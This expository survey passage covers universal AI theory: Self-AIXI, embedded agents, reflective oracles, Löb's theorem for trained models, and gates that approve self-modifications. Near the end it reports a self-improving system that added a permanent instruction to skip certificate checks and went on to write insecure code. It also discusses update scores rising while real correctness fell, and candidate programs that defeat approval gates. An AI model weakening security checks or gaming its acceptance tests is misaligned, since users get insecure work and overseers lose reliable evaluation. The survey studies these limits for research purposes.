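### Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the best response to every possible future. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace the planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ of possible environments and a mixture ζ of strategies that it might itself be following. After a history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

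Q(h, a) is the expected future reward if the agent does a now, the environment behaves as ξ predicts, and the agent later acts as ζ predicts.

Rewards further in the future count for less. The agent optimizes only its present action and treats the later ones as something to forecast.

Suppose a robot can collect $4 or enter a room with two buttons. The green button pays $10, and the red one pays nothing. AIXI plans to enter and press green. Self-AIXI instead predicts which button it would press. If it gives itself only a 30% chance of pressing green, it values the room at $3 and takes the $4. Yet once in the room it would press green, because no later choices remain to predict. It may learn from other situations that it tends to choose well, and then value the room correctly, but it might also never enter the room and discover its mistake.

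Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumed that ζ includes the agent's own strategy. They didn't construct a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle, both for ordinary computable environments and for environments that use the oracle. Self-AIXI can then learn to predict its own actions.

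The convergence proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", which concerns situations that its own behavior doesn't lead to, such as the room with the buttons in the example. Wyeth and colleagues don't address this condition, and they note that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of strategies and environments.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the condition by making Self-AIXI explore. With a small probability τ, the agent picks an action at random. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, each action always has a probability of at least 0.05, so any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A large error about what follows such a sequence would therefore cause a noticeable error in the agent's forecast of its actual future. If its overall forecast is off by less than one in a million, the expected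 error in the values it assigns along that sequence is below 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer sequences allow larger errors, but the agent gives little weight to the distant future.

Given a grain of truth, the exploring agent's expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible, where ε depends on how much the agent explores. This is weaker than full convergence to AIXI, and the original Self-AIXI still lacks a proof. Kim and Lee cite a result that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet their standard in general for ε below 1/4, so some randomness seems unavoidable.

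They prove the same for a new agent that has no model of its environment and predicts only the total reward that will follow each action. Even this agent faces the grain of truth problem, because that reward depends on its own later choices.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of the universe

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent instead assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which determines both what the agent does and what happens to it.

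The difference matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0. If an agent assigns the copy a fixed probability q of cooperating, its expected payoff is 5q + (1 − q) from defecting and only 3q from cooperating, so it defects. If it instead considers two possible universes, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, then cooperating means it is in the first and gets 3, while defecting means it is in the second and gets 1. It therefore cooperates, as Levine's programs do, but without searching for a proof. Such agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which treats one's action as evidence about the world, whereas the agents in the original model of reflective oracles follow causal decision theory. The preference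 for simple universes supports this reasoning, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

To evaluate an action, such an agent needs the probabilities of outcomes given that action, so it must assign every possible history a positive probability. The framework's term for this requirement is a *grain of uncertainty*, and including a universe in which everything happens at random satisfies it. That prevents division by zero but doesn't ensure sensible beliefs about untried actions. An agent that is certain of taking the $5 in every orderly universe has the same problem as the robot with the cosmic ray, because conditional on taking the $10, it would conclude that it lives in the random universe.

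If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe they are in, their predictions become accurate, including those about themselves. The framework obtains this grain of truth either from a reflective oracle or from a new predictor whose hypotheses can include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. This guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because those beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes. Under further conditions, the agents also approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarity.

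*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies *joint AIXI*, an agent without such a device. Joint AIXI uses ordinary Solomonoff induction to predict one sequence that contains both its actions and its observations. Its own choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so none of those hypotheses correctly describes how it chooses, and its beliefs contain no "grain of truth" about itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

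In the simplest example, the reward always equals the agent's last action, which is 0 or 1. Kusum's example had the same pattern, since each even bit repeated the bit before it, and an adversary can mislead the joint predictor in the same way. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint predictor assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to 0, whereas AIXI's usual predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The joint predictor can learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if it is normalized, which means redistributing the probability it assigns to the sequence ending.

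The failure occurs in the worst case, when a sequence of actions misleads joint AIXI's predictor. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

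## What can be computed, and whether trained AI systems need such restrictions

No computer can run joint AIXI or an agent that consults a reflective oracle. But a program can approximate some of the constructions for self-reasoning, and how useful the approximation is depends on whether anyone can tell how accurate it is.

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any accuracy we choose, such as an error below 0.001, and then stop. For a *limit-computable* number, a program only needs to keep revising its answer so that the answers converge to the right value. Wyeth and colleagues call this "arbitrary but unknown precision", because we may not know how close the current answer is.

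Suppose we want to print 1 if a certain program ever stops and 0 if it runs forever. We run the program, print 0 every second until it stops, and print 1 every second from then on. Our answers change at most once and end up correct. But even after a year of zeros, the program may still be about to stop. There is no general method for telling when the zeros are final, because it would also determine which programs run forever, which no method can do.

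| Construction | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|
| Kripke's least fixed point | Derive theorems from axioms about it, but not approach it even in the limit |
| Self-referential probabilities | Approach some of them in the limit |
| Reflective oracles | Approach some of them in the limit |
| Logical inductors | Compute each day's prices, far too slowly for practical use |
| Proof-based agents | Check any given proof, and search for proofs up to a length limit |

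### Approaching probabilities and oracles in the limit

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic, even without self-reference. A program can, however, approach them in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* starts with a list of all sentences. We go down the list and accept each sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far. Otherwise, we accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0, and averaging several such assignments gives values in between. A program can treat each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction. When it finds one, perhaps after a billion steps, it has to withdraw the sentence and reconsider every later choice. Each sentence's status changes only finitely often, but nobody can tell which change is the last.

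Adding self-reference takes another step, because the theory might prove something about the probabilities that conflicts with the reflection schema. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* prevents this conflict with a version of "playing chicken". The definition of the distribution P begins with a search for a proof that P does not have some finite pattern of values. If the search finds such a proof, P takes exactly those values. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof, and the rest of the construction can proceed. But the theory can prove almost nothing specific about P, which the post acknowledges makes P less useful to an agent that reasons about itself. A reader replied that this matters little as long as P doesn't assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, since an agent can learn the rest by observation.

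For reflective oracles, Leike and colleagues search through drafts.

1. List all queries. A draft at stage k gives the probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. Run the machines in those queries for k steps, using the draft whenever they call the oracle and allowing for rounding. Reject the draft if the results already require a different answer.
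3. Extend a surviving draft by one query and one binary digit. If no extension passes the test, go back and try another draft.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a draft that passes the tests at every stage. The search therefore never runs out of drafts, and each answer eventually stops changing. But a draft can pass a million tests and fail the next one, which may change the answer to the first query from 0 to 1.

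No algorithm can supply the missing error bound. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. Let M be a machine that runs this program on the query "Does M return 1 with probability above 1/2?" and returns 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. M uses no randomness, so the oracle must answer the query with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to reveal that answer, and M then returns the opposite value, which contradicts the oracle's answer. The liar machine caused no contradiction because it received only one random answer from the oracle, whereas M computes the probability of each answer.

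Most reflective oracles cannot be computed, even in the limit. If a machine runs forever without consulting the oracle, the oracle can answer as if the machine always returned 1 or as if it always returned 0. There are infinitely many such machines, and either answer is allowed for each one independently, so the oracle's answers can encode any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. There are more such sequences than there are programs to compute them.

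Limit-computability also only partly answers the objection that agents must share an oracle. Two agents that run the same search will eventually settle on the same oracle, but if one has run it for longer, they may be using different approximations in the meantime.

A machine with access to the oracle itself can find the probabilities it needs to any chosen accuracy by repeated halving, so the unknown error comes entirely from approximating the oracle. Kusum notes that an ordinary, deterministic oracle would not be enough, because the best predictor for machines that use it is only limit-computable, even with access to that oracle.

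Logical inductors avoid the problem because their standard applies to the beliefs they hold on the way to the coherent limit. A program computes each day's prices exactly, although how far they are from that limit remains unknown. The obstacle is the amount of computation. If the day's orders involve 100 sentences and the algorithm tries prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists, and checking one directly can mean considering up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values.

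### Whether Löb's theorem applies to a trained model

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for what comes next in a text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. It has no axioms or rules of inference, so some people conclude that Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

Löb's proof does not carry over to a language model's beliefs, if we can speak of beliefs here, because it needs a theory that contains everything that follows from its sentences. A language model may accept φ and "if φ, then ψ" but reject ψ. It may also contradict itself without accepting every other sentence. So it can treat its later conclusions as reliable without being led to a proof that opening a floodgate is safe, though this gives it no reason to think those conclusions are reliable.

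Others reply that the limits return when a system has to verify its own changes. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorems to the formal theories in which a generative model's results are verified, and concludes that unrestricted self-verification is impossible in those theories. If a model writes a formal proof that its successor is safe, Löb's theorem limits what the proof can establish, even if it doesn't limit the model itself. The limit comes from the theory in which the proof is written, so it applies whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof.

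The recursion theorem applies more broadly than Löb's theorem because it concerns programs and needs no axioms. A trained network, together with the code that runs it, is a program.

### A gate for self-improvement

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses the recursion theorem to study systems that propose changes to themselves. A *gate*, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, must decide whether to replace the current agent, a program p, with a proposed program q. In the main example, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0, even if it runs forever. An ideal gate would accept q exactly when q scores higher than p, but no program can do this for every p and q.

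1. Let p be a program that prints 0, so its score is 0.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on p and q, prints 0 if the gate accepts q, and prints 1 if the gate rejects it.
3. If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

This restates the opening question about answering no in terms of a software update. The proof assumes that the gate always reaches a decision and that candidates can run the gate's code. It also assumes that the score depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that at least two behaviors score differently. Moser and colleagues checked the main theorems in Lean.

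Several obvious remedies fail. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists. Using a gate that relies on random coin flips and errs at most a third of the time doesn't help, because a program could compute the gate's likelier decision by working through all possible coin flips. Requiring a program only to find some improvement in a list of proposals also fails, even if the program can read the code that generates the list.

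The result for gates is not very surprising because, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, it is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide a nontrivial question about the behavior of all programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, but it doesn't show that training or automated search would tend to produce such candidates. The limit also applies to a gate that somebody else runs on another computer, so it isn't specific to self-verification.

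A gate can meet half of the requirement by rejecting every change, which keeps out all the bad ones, or by accepting every change, which lets in all the good ones. A more useful gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites itself. If its proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. A proof that q is better than p has to show that p never prints 1. If p runs forever, there may be no such proof, and the gate then keeps p even though it is useless.

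Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the test. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, the gate can simulate all of them. Running the gate no longer helps the troublesome q, because that takes more than T steps.

But a limited test can mislead over many updates. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly, but always after the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update brings one slow task within the limit and makes the agent fail another slow one. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

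### Approximate trust and measured self-prediction

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, do without exact self-verification and ask only for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded number of steps. Their program recovers its own source code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. They prove five results:

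- A series of such modifications can reach any program text.
- A self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to itself must include a description of itself and a part that interprets the description.
- No evaluator that always stops can decide in general whether a modified program meets a given standard of performance.
- With a suitable evaluator and method of modification, these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines.
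- They then inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee: given consistent axioms and a formally defined utility, each rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search for another.

These theorems don't measure how wrong the approximate trust can be. A change that looks good for T steps may be harmful afterward, as the ten-task example shows. The first theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. It still supports Zhang and colleagues' practical conclusion that a safety rule stored in code the program can rewrite isn't guaranteed to survive, so something outside the program's control has to enforce it.

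The paper contains no new measurements. Zhang and colleagues conclude from other people's experiments that present language models have only fragmentary knowledge of themselves. They note that a model's weights are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once, and they found no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. An agent built around a model may rewrite the surrounding code without changing the model itself.

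Binder and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions of its own behavior with those of a second model trained to predict the first model's behavior. On cases held back from training, the first model's predictions were significantly better. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that its observable behavior did not provide.

Song and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion after testing 21 language models on grammar. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences with its answers to direct questions about grammar. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but they did not. In a related experiment, models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are, but no better than they could estimate another model's.

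Both findings may be right, since a model could have inside information about some of its behavior but not about its grammatical judgments. But in these experiments the correct prediction did not depend on the prediction itself, so they don't test how a model handles the paradoxes. A preliminary study by Bae (2026) came closer by prompting models with material based on the liar paradox, and found more contradictory outputs. Even so, a contradictory answer about the liar is much less serious than inconsistency in a classical theory, which makes every statement provable.

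Failures in systems that already modify themselves look more like the ten-task example. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness by outside measures fell. In one experiment, some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which software normally doesn't trust, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. A bad test caused this failure, and a stronger logic would not have prevented it.

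### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Exact theories of reflection are more likely to describe trained models that come close to meeting the theories' assumptions. Researchers could test a model's coherence by asking it for the probabilities of a claim, its negation and several logically equivalent versions of the claim. Theorems about coherent reasoners have little bearing on a model whose answers are far from coherent, but they become more relevant if the errors shrink as models improve.

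Researchers could also turn the daily liar into an experiment. A model states the probability that a light will come on, and a simple program turns the light on exactly when that probability is below 50%. The model sees the result and keeps learning over many rounds. If it behaves like a logical inductor, its stated probability will approach 50%, and the results will have no pattern that an efficient observer could exploit. If the model kept saying 20%, or if an observer kept finding such patterns, the theory would describe the model poorly over that period. No finite experiment could refute the theory completely, because its guarantees hold only in the limit.

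Tests of self-prediction need to compare the model with an outside predictor of similar ability that has seen the same examples. Zhang and colleagues cite a further criterion from Song and colleagues, that a model's access to its own states must be more reliable than an observer's or take less computation. Even a clear advantage over the observer would not show that the model has grounds for self-trust.

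The most direct test of the Löbian obstacle would use a system that changes itself only after finding a proof. Researchers could collect the useful changes it rejects, judging usefulness by independent tests with longer time limits. For each one, they could first give the system more time to search, and then add a reflection principle for the theory it uses. If more time is usually enough, the main problem is the time it takes to find proofs. If many changes become provable only with the added principle, the Löbian obstacle is limiting a real system.
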